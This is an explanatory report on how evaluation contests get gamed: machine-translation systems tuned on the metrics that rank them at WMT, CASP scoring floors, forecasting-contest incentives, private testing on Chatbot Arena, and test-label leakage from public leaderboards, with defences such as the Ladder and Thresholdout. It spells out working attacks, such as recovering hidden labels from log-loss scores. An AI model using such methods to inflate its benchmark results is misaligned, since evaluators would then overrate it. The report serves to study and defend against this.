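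In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B chose its translations by MBR with COMET. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that it came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. They conclude that systems can overfit to automatic scores, especially when they use MBR with the metric used to score them. This is metric gaming as defined here, because new test sentences would not remove the advantage.

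*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that annotators judged. Its developers had trained it with two metrics as rewards, XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA, the second of which uses a large language model to judge the translation.

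The table ranks the two systems by average human score, leaving out the human translations that the annotators also judged. It covers only the language pairs in which each system led AutoRank.

| | Unbabel-Tower70B, 2024 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language pairs led in AutoRank | 11 | 15 |
| Of these, first by human score | 1 | 1 |
| Median place by human score | 3rd | 4th |
| Lowest place by human score | 6th | 13th |

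Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because a system in first place cannot rise and many of the differences in human scores are too small to be statistically reliable. Counting statistical ties, Unbabel-Tower70B was in the leading group for 8 of the 11 language pairs. Still, a system would be unlikely to come first in every pair by luck alone.

The thirteenth place was for translation from English into Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AutoRank, but annotators gave it 3.2 points out of 100, against 77.0 for GPT-4.1. The likely reason is that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task asked for the Egyptian variety. Kocmi and colleagues note that quality estimation metrics would probably miss this error, because their input usually doesn't specify the target language. Training on metrics may not have caused the error, since CommandR7B,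 a general-purpose model that the organisers added, scored only 3.7. But training on a metric that misses the error would have done little to correct it.

Metric training also cannot easily explain the result for Maasai. The organisers considered the learned metrics unproven for that language, so they ranked systems only by chrF++, a version of chrF. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by chrF++ but fifth by the annotators' scores, which were below 10 points for every system.

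The organisers had tried to prevent this kind of advantage. According to WMT, they planned to rank the 2025 systems with a panel of language models as judges to "minimize the metric bias". The final AutoRank combined GEMBA, run with two language models, with MetricX, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that some entrants had used GEMBA directly as a reward. When releasing the automatic results, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that these might favour systems that used reranking or MBR.

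AutoRank also affected the official results, because the organisers could not afford to have people judge every system. In 2025 they aimed to have people judge 18 systems per language pair. They first took the eight best systems in the constrained track, which is for openly released models of up to 20 billion parameters, and filled the remaining places in order of AutoRank. Systems that were not selected kept their automatic rank as their official result. A team that optimised for the metrics could therefore take a place from a team with better translations without any annotator comparing the two.

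The rules for 2026 removed that filter. WMT promised human evaluation for every system that wasn't obviously broken, though it might leave out the weakest unconstrained systems if too many teams entered. It also said it would not release preliminary automatic results. The conference programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists the findings under the title *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

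### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the general problem metric interference. It occurs when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. If h(x) is the system's translation of a text x, and r is the reference, an ordinary evaluation calculates M(x, h(x), r). Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric M′, so the evaluation becomes

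M(x, h(x; M′), r),

where M′ is either M itself or a metric that shares some of M's errors.

The usual precaution is to optimise with one metric and evaluate with another. Pombal and colleagues doubted that this was enough, because most learned metrics have similar designs and training data. The 2024 results were already an example. The organisers blamed the use of COMET for both MBR and ranking, but Pombal and colleagues report that AutoRank that year combined MetricX with CometKiwi. Unbabel-Tower70B thus seems to have gained its advantage through metrics related to the one it had optimised.

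In their first experiment, they drew four training sets of 80,000 examples each from a pool of 10 million translated examples. One set was random, and the other three contained the examples that scored best on CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX respectively. They trained a copy of the small language model Gemma-2B on each set. For English to Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection got the best score on that metric. The three filtered models also beat the random one on most of the other metrics, so filtering probably helped, but it was impossible to tell from the scores which filter was best. Filtering of this kind is common at WMT, and in 2025 the organisers published CometKiwi scores for the training data to make it easier.

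The second experiment tested MBR. Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the 2024 entry, to generate 20 candidates per text, and chose among them with different metrics. These are some of the results for English to Chinese, with higher scores better throughout:

| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
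| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Choosing by COMET raised COMET by more than a point and slightly lowered BLEURT, and choosing by BLEURT did the reverse. A gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people prefer the better-scoring system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think this is probably an overestimate under interference. The lower chrF scores are weak evidence of harm, because chrF penalises any unusual choice of words. English to Chinese also showed the clearest effects of the four language pairs tested. In the other three, the learned metrics all agreed on whether MBR had helped.

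Scores for individual texts showed more clearly where the disagreement came from. When Pombal and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion one, both using greedy decoding, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of texts. When they compared the small model with and without COMET-based MBR, the two metrics agreed for about 63% of texts, but for roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. MBR with BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly but less strongly. The same distortion appeared in the 2024 round, where COMET gains were a poorer guide to human ratings for the system that used MBR.

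Language models used as judges were no harder to game. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a model built for judging text, to choose Chinese-to-English translations, the average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, estimates what COMET would have given a translation if nobody had optimised for it. It works in three steps:

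1. Take translations from a system that did not use metrics, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a statistical model, in this case a random forest, to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. For the optimised system, replace each COMET score with the model's prediction.

Pombal and colleagues tested this on comparisons between Unbabel-Tower70B and its rivals from 2024. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 when a metric ranks every pair of systems as people do and with the same statistical confidence. MintAdjust scored 0.828, the same as uncorrected COMET to three decimal places. On comparisons with only the three strongest language models, it scored 0.685, compared with 0.678 for COMET and 0.648 for AutoRank. The gain over COMET is very small and is based on 32 pairs of systems. A version that used only reference-based metrics as inputs scored 0.851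 across all comparisons, but they found that combination by trying several on the same test data. Using other metrics as inputs is also a problem in principle, because interference distorts them too.

The comparison also counts against the usual precaution of evaluating with a metric other than the one optimised. Individually, XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi all ranked the systems slightly less accurately than COMET, which the team had optimised.

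### Do the translations get better too?

A defender of these methods can reply that if COMET usually gives higher scores to better translations, choosing by COMET should usually improve them, and that this may make a biased ranking acceptable. Human ratings mostly support the claim that translations improve. Pombal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people consistently preferred the output of metric-based decoding to that of greedy decoding. An abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* describes a method that trains a model towards a quality estimation metric, and reports that human evaluation confirmed the improvement.

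The WMT rankings support the same conclusion. Unbabel-Tower70B was the best system from a participating team in 2024, and Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best constrained system in 2025. Annotators in 2025 also ranked Algharb first for English to Chinese, ahead of the human translation and all the large commercial models. Algharb has 14 billion parameters and used both MBR and quality estimation. Rankings are weaker evidence than a direct comparison, though, because these systems also differed from their rivals in training data and underlying model.

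Optimising a metric thus seems to improve translations on average, but by less than the metric suggests. That may be good enough for a developer who wants a better system, but it is a bigger problem for an organiser, who has to compare a system that was optimised for the metric with one that was not.

### What differs from CASP

Three of AutoRank's five components in 2025, the two GEMBA judges and CometKiwi, needed no reference translation, so an entrant could run them on a translation before submitting it. The other two, MetricX and XCOMET, can also run without a reference, but the scores may differ from those the organisers obtain with one.

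A CASP team can run a check such as MolProbity itself, but it can only estimate its GDT_TS or lDDT. If its estimates wrongly favour a certain kind of structure, the team submits a worse model and loses points when the assessors compare it with the experimental structure. At WMT, a team can choose its translations with the same metric that the organisers use to score them. If that metric wrongly favours a certain kind of translation, the error can affect both the choice and the score, and only the human annotators can catch it.

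## How ranking rules reward gambles and extra entries

Organisers combine the scores of entries into a ranking, and entrants care about their place in it. Some ranking rules reward entrants for taking risks that lower the expected quality of their work. Others reward them for entering many times and keeping the best result.

### Where CASP stops counting failures

A raw score of 60 may be excellent for one protein and poor for another, so CASP assessors compare each model with the other models of the same protein. They use the z-score,

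z = (s − μ) / σ,

where s is the model's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for that target. Croll and colleagues set out the procedure that recent rounds have shared:

1. Calculate a z-score for every model of a target.
2. Remove the models with z-scores below −2 as possible outliers.
3. Recalculate the mean, the standard deviation and the z-scores from the models that remain.
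4. Set every negative z-score to zero.

The assessors then add up each group's z-scores over all targets. Without steps 2 and 3, a few very poor models would lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation, making the other models look more alike than they are. Step 4 is meant to reduce the penalty on groups that test novel methods, which may work very well on some targets and fail badly on others. Under a plain sum, those failures could cancel the successes.

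But a floor at zero can also make a worse method win. Suppose a safe method scores 0.3 on every target, while a gamble scores +2 or −2 with equal chance. The gamble averages 0, so the safe method is better, and a floor at −2 doesn't change that. A floor at zero turns each −2 into 0, which raises the gamble's average to 1.0, and the gamble wins. With the zero floor, the gamble is worth taking if it succeeds more than 15% of the time, compared with 57.5% with the floor at −2.

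Even with the lower floor, a gamble can beat the safe method by luck. The main phase of the 2024 round had 74 evaluation units. If each counts equally, the safe method totals 22.2 points, and the gamble averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 17. This gives the gamble about a 10% chance of finishing ahead. If ten groups gamble independently, the chance that at least one beats the safe method is about 65%.

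Yuan and colleagues tried floors of 0 and −2 when they assessed single proteins in 2024, and preferred −2 because it separated the groups better. Most groups now predict most targets well, so the differences between them are small, and the assessors considered it important that a group produce good models every time. A floor of 0 hides some of these differences because it gives the same score to a model slightly below average and to a complete failure. They also gave −2 for a missing prediction, which penalizes skipping a hard target.

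They did not mention gambling as a reason, and their floor still protects experimental prediction methods to some extent, because a model six standard deviations below the mean loses no more than one at −2. In the same round, *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) kept the zero floor for most rankings of how well groups estimate model accuracy, and usually gave missing predictions a zero. A zero floor makes sense while a problem is unsolved and a new idea that works half the time is valuable, but it makes less sense once users expect a method to work on any protein they give it.

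### Why forecasters stop being honest

In a forecasting contest, entrants give probabilities for events such as the results of basketball games. Organisers usually score them with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting what they believe. A common one is the quadratic rule,

R(y, x) = 1 − (y − x)²,

where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports y gives up (y − p)² in expected score. If organisers paid every forecaster according to their score, honesty would be the best policy.

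Most contests reward only the top scorers, which changes entrants' incentives. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who want to do better than a rival and found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than their true beliefs.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Ann believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening, and Ben believes 90%. If both report their beliefs, Ann wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating lowers her expected score by only 0.0225 and quadruples her chance of winning.

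Real entrants do plan around their rivals. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest on the US college basketball tournament, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and the forecasts his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this harms the organiser because the forecasts are no longer honest and entrants spend effort guessing what others will do.

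Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that forecasters can still gain from dishonest reports in contests with many events, contrary to what many people had assumed. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the rivals know nothing, so the rivals report about 50% for everything. If the favoured outcome of each event has a 90% chance and there are at least 32 events, the expert is more likely to win by reporting 70% than by reporting honestly. Against rivals who report exactly 50%, an honest expert loses if more than 30% of the outcomes are upsets, while an expert who reports 70% loses only if more than 40% are. The expert gives up some expected score to reduce the risk of losing.

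The benefit is very small in this case, because with 32 events an honest expert would lose only about one contest in 1,200. Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will be roughly honest if both think they can win and each is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes. Exaggeration by weaker entrants is probably the more serious problem in practice, especially when there are few events and many rivals.

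### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule, meaning one that always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes, can make honesty strictly the best choice in every situation. Such a rule can produce only a finite number of results, but a forecaster can report any number between 0 and 1. Some different reports must therefore lead to the same results, and a forecaster has no reason to prefer an honest report over another that leads to the same results.

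Their solution is a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. For one event and n forecasters, the organiser does the following:

1. Score each forecast with a proper scoring rule that gives values between 0 and 1.
2. Give every forecaster a starting chance of 1/n.
3. Raise or lower that chance according to how far the forecaster's score, Rᵢ, is above or below the average score of the others, R̄₋ᵢ:

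   fᵢ = 1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − R̄₋ᵢ).

4. Draw the winner at random with these chances.

The chances always add up to 1, because whatever one forecaster gains, the others lose between them. Forecasters can affect their own chance only through their own score, and the proper scoring rule gives them the highest expected score when they report honestly, so honesty also maximises their chance. The idea of measuring each forecaster against the average of the others comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which used it to set payments. Dividing each score by the total of all scores would bias the forecasts, because the total differs between outcomes.

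In the example with Ben, Ann now thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%, so exaggerating no longer improves her chances.

ELF's drawback is that it chooses the winner almost at random. If the event's true probability is 90%, Ben is the better forecaster, but ELF picks him only 50.5% of the time. Choosing the highest scorer would pick him 90% of the time if both forecasters were honest. With n forecasters and one event, ELF gives no one more than a 2/n chance of winning, so the best of 100 forecasters would win at most 2% of the time.

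For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as they believe the events are independent.

ELF may need an impractical number of events. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that, with n forecasters, this number grows in proportion to n log n, compared with log n for the usual highest-score rule when forecasters are honest. If the constants are similar, a contest with 100 forecasters would need about 100 times as many events under ELF. A related mechanism adds random noise to the selection of the winner and needs only about log n events, but it makes forecasters only approximately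 honest. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either mechanism.

Their own proposal needs no lottery and scores each forecaster against a combination of the others' predictions, weighted by how well they matched the outcomes. This reduces the role of luck, since a forecaster who sensibly gave an event a 6% chance loses little if it happens anyway. But the method is too complicated for them to analyse its incentives directly, so they have not shown that it makes forecasters honest.

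### The best of several entries

An entrant can also benefit from luck by entering several times and keeping the best result. Suppose N entries are equally good, and each measured score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will then be too high by the following amounts:

| Number of entries | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
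|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best score, in units of σ | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The first few extra entries help most. Going from 27 entries to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard deviation.

The entries usually also differ in quality. If their true quality has standard deviation τ, a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average entry reflects real quality. Testing many entries therefore helps to find a better one, but it also makes that entry look better than it is.

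In CASP, the best of a group's five models really is closest to the experimental structure, apart from experimental error. But a biologist would not know which of the five to use. Yuan and colleagues found that for many leading groups, the model marked as first was the best only slightly more often than the 20% expected from a random choice. PEZYFoldings did much better, with its first model being the best in 30 of 74 cases.

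The rule also affects the ranking. Yuan and colleagues based their main ranking on each group's best models, and Jianyi Yang's laboratory came first. It stayed first when they counted only first models, but the public server for AlphaFold3, DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold2, rose to second place and was not statistically worse than Yang's laboratory.

Counting only a group's best model also weakens the floor at −2. A group can submit the safe method from the earlier example as one model and the gamble as another. It scores 2 if the gamble succeeds, which happens half the time, and 0.3 otherwise, for an average of 1.15. The floor never applies, because the failed gamble does not count. In 2024, few groups submitted an optional sixth model, which had to use sequence alignments supplied by the organisers. Yuan and colleagues suggest counting this model towards the ranking in future rounds to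 encourage more groups to take part, which would give each group another attempt that cannot lower its score.

A laboratory can also enter several groups, which gives it more chances to come first. In 2024, the top three groups were all from Yang's laboratory, and in the main phase two groups named MULTICOM came next. Luck is unlikely to explain the Yang groups' lead, which was statistically significant when the assessors resampled the targets 1,000 times. The assessors named the laboratory as the winner instead of a single group.

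### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

1 / (1 + 10^((βⱼ − βᵢ)/400)).

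A model rated 10 points above another should win about 51.4% of their contests, and one rated 50 points higher should win about 57%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested several versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories tested none. The paper acknowledges that many of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

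The number of points this gained is less clear. Singh and colleagues report their simulated gain as about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for 10 versions in another. The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

An experiment on the real site provides better evidence. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise, but selecting the best of several entries exploits this noise. The intervals extended about 20 points in each direction. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 22 points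 too high.

Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This seems plausible for versions of equal quality. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error would be about 6 points, so the highest of 50 ratings would be about 14 points too high. Arena also argues that the bias shrinks towards zero as the published model collects new votes. Even so, an 11-point gain could move a model up several places where ratings are close.

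Real versions also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Arena considers it good if private testing helps companies find their best model. But a company that enters only once does not get this help, and Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one as a result.

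The two sides also disagree about whether the testing was fair. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies. Arena says that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could use them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. But Arena also promised to revise the policy to explicitly allow every company to test multiple versions. Some entrants may therefore not have known that they could.

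Private versions also give companies more user prompts to train on, which is a form of adaptive reuse. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about ratings from human voters. The experiment still shows that training on Arena prompts can produce a large gain on similar prompts without a matching gain elsewhere.

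Meta's published entry also differed from the version that people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick entry was customised for human preference. Arena then added the downloadable version. New votes would not have corrected this problem, because they would only have made the customised version's score more precise.

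Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every version tested, with no option to withdraw it, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on April 30, 2026, include neither measure. All companies may test multiple versions, subject to the system's capacity. Arena gives them the results privately, and they can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Once testing of a public model begins, though, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

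Arena relies mainly on new votes to correct the bias. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after the release. In 2025 Arena proposed requiring 2,000 new votes, and only for companies that tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The 2026 rules apply to every anonymously tested model but do not give a number. If a score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, adding 2,000 new ones would reduce the error to about 7 points, while discarding the old votes would remove it. Arena also requires a model offered early on the site to be identical to the one the company later releases, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

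*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that sorting any leaderboard favours models that had good luck as well as ability, even if organisers test each model only once on items that nobody has seen. A limit of one entry per company would therefore not make the top score unbiased.

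## How a public leaderboard leaks its test set, and how to slow the leak

Luck alone inflates scores only within fairly narrow limits. Those limits widen once entrants use their scores to choose the next entry, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers.

### Where the usual error bound fails

Suppose entrants hand in k models before anyone has seen a score. For a single model f, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured error R̂ on n test items is likely to be from the true error R:

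Pr(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n).

The chance that at least one of the k models misses by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, or 2k exp(−2ε²n). Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the result equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With 4,000 test items and 95% confidence, the error ε is 2.1 percentage points for one model, 3.5 for 400 models and 4.7 for a million. The error grows only with the square root of log k, where k is the number of models, so if the entrants fixed all their models in advance, an organiser can test a huge number of them on one test set. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates how much this kind of chance error affects the top scores on 14 benchmarks and adjusts them by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. The correction treats the pool of models as fixed, so it does not cover models that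 developers chose by their earlier scores on the same items.

Hoeffding's inequality is the step that fails for those models, because it holds only for a model chosen independently of the test items.

The bound holds again if we count every model that the entrant might have submitted had the scores come out differently. Even if each score revealed only "better" or "worse", there would be 2ᵏ possible models after k scores. Replacing k with 2ᵏ makes ε grow with √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n). For 400 scores and 4,000 items, ε rises from 3.5 to about 19 points. That is only an upper limit, but a very simple attack reaches more than half of it.

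### Climbing with random guesses

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe the attack in *The Ladder*. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, half of them yes, and the leaderboard shows accuracy on 4,000 public items. The attacker never looks at the data:

1. Submit 400 sets of random answers, and note each score.
2. Keep every set that scored above 50%. In every set that scored below 50%, change each yes to no and each no to yes.
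3. For each item, take the answer that most of the 400 sets now give, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sets. The program Hardt used for his simulations in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) flips them instead, so every submission provides some information. After 400 submissions, the public score is about 57% with discarding and about 60% with flipping.

The 60% comes from adding up very small advantages. A random set's score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.79 percentage points. Its average distance from 50% is about 0.8 times that, or 0.63 points, so after the flipping each set is right on about 50.63% of the public items. On any one item, an average of 202.5 of the 400 votes are right, and 200 would be a tie. The number of right votes has a standard deviation of 10, so the average is a quarter of a standard deviation above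 a tie. A normal variable with that average is above 200 about 60% of the time.

In general, the average lead over a tie is k/√(2πn) votes and the standard deviation is √k/2, so the lead is √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations. Near its centre, the normal curve turns each standard deviation into 1/√(2π) of extra probability. Multiplying the two gives

public accuracy ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) √(k/n).

Hardt proves the √(k/n) growth for k up to n. The attacker doesn't need to know which items are public. The scores contain no information about the private items, so the final entry is still a random guess on those.

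| Random submissions | Best single one, public items | Majority vote, public items | Majority vote, private items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 69.3% | 50% |

Picking the luckiest of many entries gains very little, as the fixed-in-advance bound predicts. The large gain comes from combining them.

An analyst can do much the same without meaning to cheat. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records (the test items) and 10,000 attributes per record. The attributes and labels were all random. The analyst picked the attributes that correlated most strongly with the label in the training data, dropped those whose correlation in the holdout was weak or had the opposite sign, and combined the rest into a simple classifier. With 500 attributes,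 it scored over 63% on both the training and the holdout data, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. Checking attributes against the holdout looks like good practice, which is why an honest analyst might do it, but each attribute that passed brought in a little information about the holdout labels, just as each random submission does.

### Reading labels from log-loss

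Some metrics leak much faster than accuracy. Many contests ask for probabilities and score them by log-loss,

−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the entry gave to the right answer for item i. Each item adds its own penalty to the total, and the entrant chooses what the possible penalties are.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two items and three classes. For the first item, the attacker submits class probabilities of e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder, so the penalty is 2, 1 or about 0.70, depending on the true class. For the second, the probabilities are e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder, for a penalty of 8, 4 or about 0.02. The nine possible totals are all different. If the reported log-loss is an average of 3, the total is 6, which can only be 2 + 4, so the first item belongs to the first class and the second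 item to the second.

Whitehill tried this in a 2017 Kaggle contest on classifying cervical images. In the contest's first stage, Kaggle reported the log-loss on all 512 test images and allowed five submissions a day. Whitehill probed four images at a time, and later six. He gave the images he had not yet probed equal probabilities for every class, so he knew how much they added to the loss. Six images have 729 possible labellings, and the reported score has to be precise enough to tell them apart. He could not find suitable probabilities for seven images.

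After fewer than 100 submissions, Whitehill had all 512 labels, a log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants, without training a model. Kaggle had meant the first stage mainly to inform entrants. The final ranking used a test set four times as large, on which he fell to 225th. That was still above most of the field, perhaps because the final test set included the 512 images whose labels he knew. He advised judging entrants only on items that had never contributed to a reported score.

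Noise may not stop this kind of attack. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) shows that an attacker can recover all the labels for any number of classes, even from scores with some noise added. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) extends this to other loss functions, if the attacker knows the maximum size of the noise and the score covers every item. Contests usually score a hidden subset of the test set, but Whitehill showed in a simulation that an attack can work there too, as long as the subset stays the same.

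### Submission limits and rounding

Most organisers limit how often a team can submit, and many round the scores. By the formula for the random-vote attack, five submissions a day for 60 days, or 300 in total, would be enough to inflate a score on 4,000 items by about 9 points. Halving that inflation would require cutting the submissions to a quarter. A limit also restricts honest teams, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* objects that it keeps them from refining their models.

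Rounding scores protects the test set less than one might expect. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. For 4,000 items, that is 1.6 points. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which would be too fine to stop the attack on test sets of up to 10 billion items.

Rounding to whole percentage points would not help either. About half of the random sets would have scores that round to 50%, and the attacker could leave them out. The remaining sets are the most informative about the labels, and a majority vote among them would score about 61%, slightly more than with exact scores. Rounding is more useful against the log-loss attack, which depends on small differences between scores.

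### The Ladder

A leaderboard only has to show each team's best result, and Blum and Hardt use this fact in the Ladder, the algorithm that gives their paper its name. The organiser chooses a margin η and treats each submission as follows:

1. Calculate its error on the public items.
2. If this is lower than the team's published best by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
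3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Random guessing gains little under this rule. Once a lucky set becomes the team's best, most later sets fail to beat it, so their scores stay hidden. Even with no margin, 400 random sets would produce only six or seven new bests on average, giving the attacker that many useful votes instead of 400.

The guarantee covers what Blum and Hardt call leaderboard error, the largest gap at any time between the published best Rₜ and the true error of the best model so far:

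max over t of |min over i ≤ t of R(fᵢ) − Rₜ|.

The proof works by counting the models that the entrant might have submitted. Errors lie between 0 and 1, and each published improvement must exceed the margin η, so the published best can improve only about 1/η times. The times and values of these improvements determine everything the entrant has seen, and recording them takes about (1/η) log(k/η) bits, whereas a full list of scores takes at least one bit per submission. A union bound over the possible histories then gives an error of order √(log(kn)/(ηn)), and the margin adds up to η. A larger margin reduces the first term and increases the second. Balancing the two gives a margin and a total error that are both of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

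The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm. But the guarantee is weak for a contest of ordinary size. With 4,000 items and 400 submissions, the theorem's full formula limits the error to about 21 points at 95% confidence, while the attack gains only 10 points without any defence. With 4,000 submissions, the attack would gain about 29 points, and the limit would rise only to 23. The theorem also requires a margin of about 7 points here, which would hide nearly every improvement in a real contest.

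Blum and Hardt therefore offer a second version that calculates its margin from the data. It publishes a new score if the error has fallen by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across items, of the difference between the new model's errors and those of the previous best. If exactly one of the two models is right on 200 of the 4,000 items, the new model must be right on at least 108 of those 200, an improvement of 0.4 percentage points. The required improvement is larger when the models differ on more items. The rule resembles a significance test at a level of about 0.15, but Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because such a test is not strictly valid once earlier scores have influenced the new model.

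Blum and Hardt tested this version with the random-vote attack on 12,000 simulated labels, 4,000 of them public. Under Kaggle's method, the public score quickly diverged from the true score as submissions increased. Under the Ladder, its error was no larger than chance would produce for that many random entries. This held even after they adapted the attack so that only sets that improved the published score got a vote.

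They also replayed the 1,785 valid submissions to Kaggle's photo-quality contest through the Ladder. The top ten hardly changed. On the private leaderboard, the sixth and eighth entries swapped places, and on the public one, the fifth entry dropped to seventh and the two below it each moved up a place. These differences were not statistically significant. The replay suggests that the Ladder does little damage to a ranking, but it can't show how well the Ladder prevents overfitting, because that contest had little to prevent. It also can't show how people would work with less feedback, because the entrants had seen all their scores.

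### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues had a broader aim. They wanted an analyst to be able to ask almost any question about a holdout set, and not only which model is best. Their method, Thresholdout, compares each answer on the holdout with the answer on the training data, which the analyst can use freely:

1. Calculate the model's score on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T, adjusted by a little random noise, return the training score.
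3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with noise added, and reduce a budget B by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

An analyst whose model does equally well on the training and holdout sets learns only that it has not overfitted. The analyst sees a holdout score only when the model has overfitted, and that score has noise added to it.

The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means that changing any one record barely changes the probability of any answer. Researchers first developed differential privacy to protect people in medical and other databases. Dwork and colleagues prove that an analyst who sees the holdout only through such an algorithm is very unlikely to find a model that overfits it. The analyst cannot fit the quirks of particular items if no single item noticeably affects the answers.

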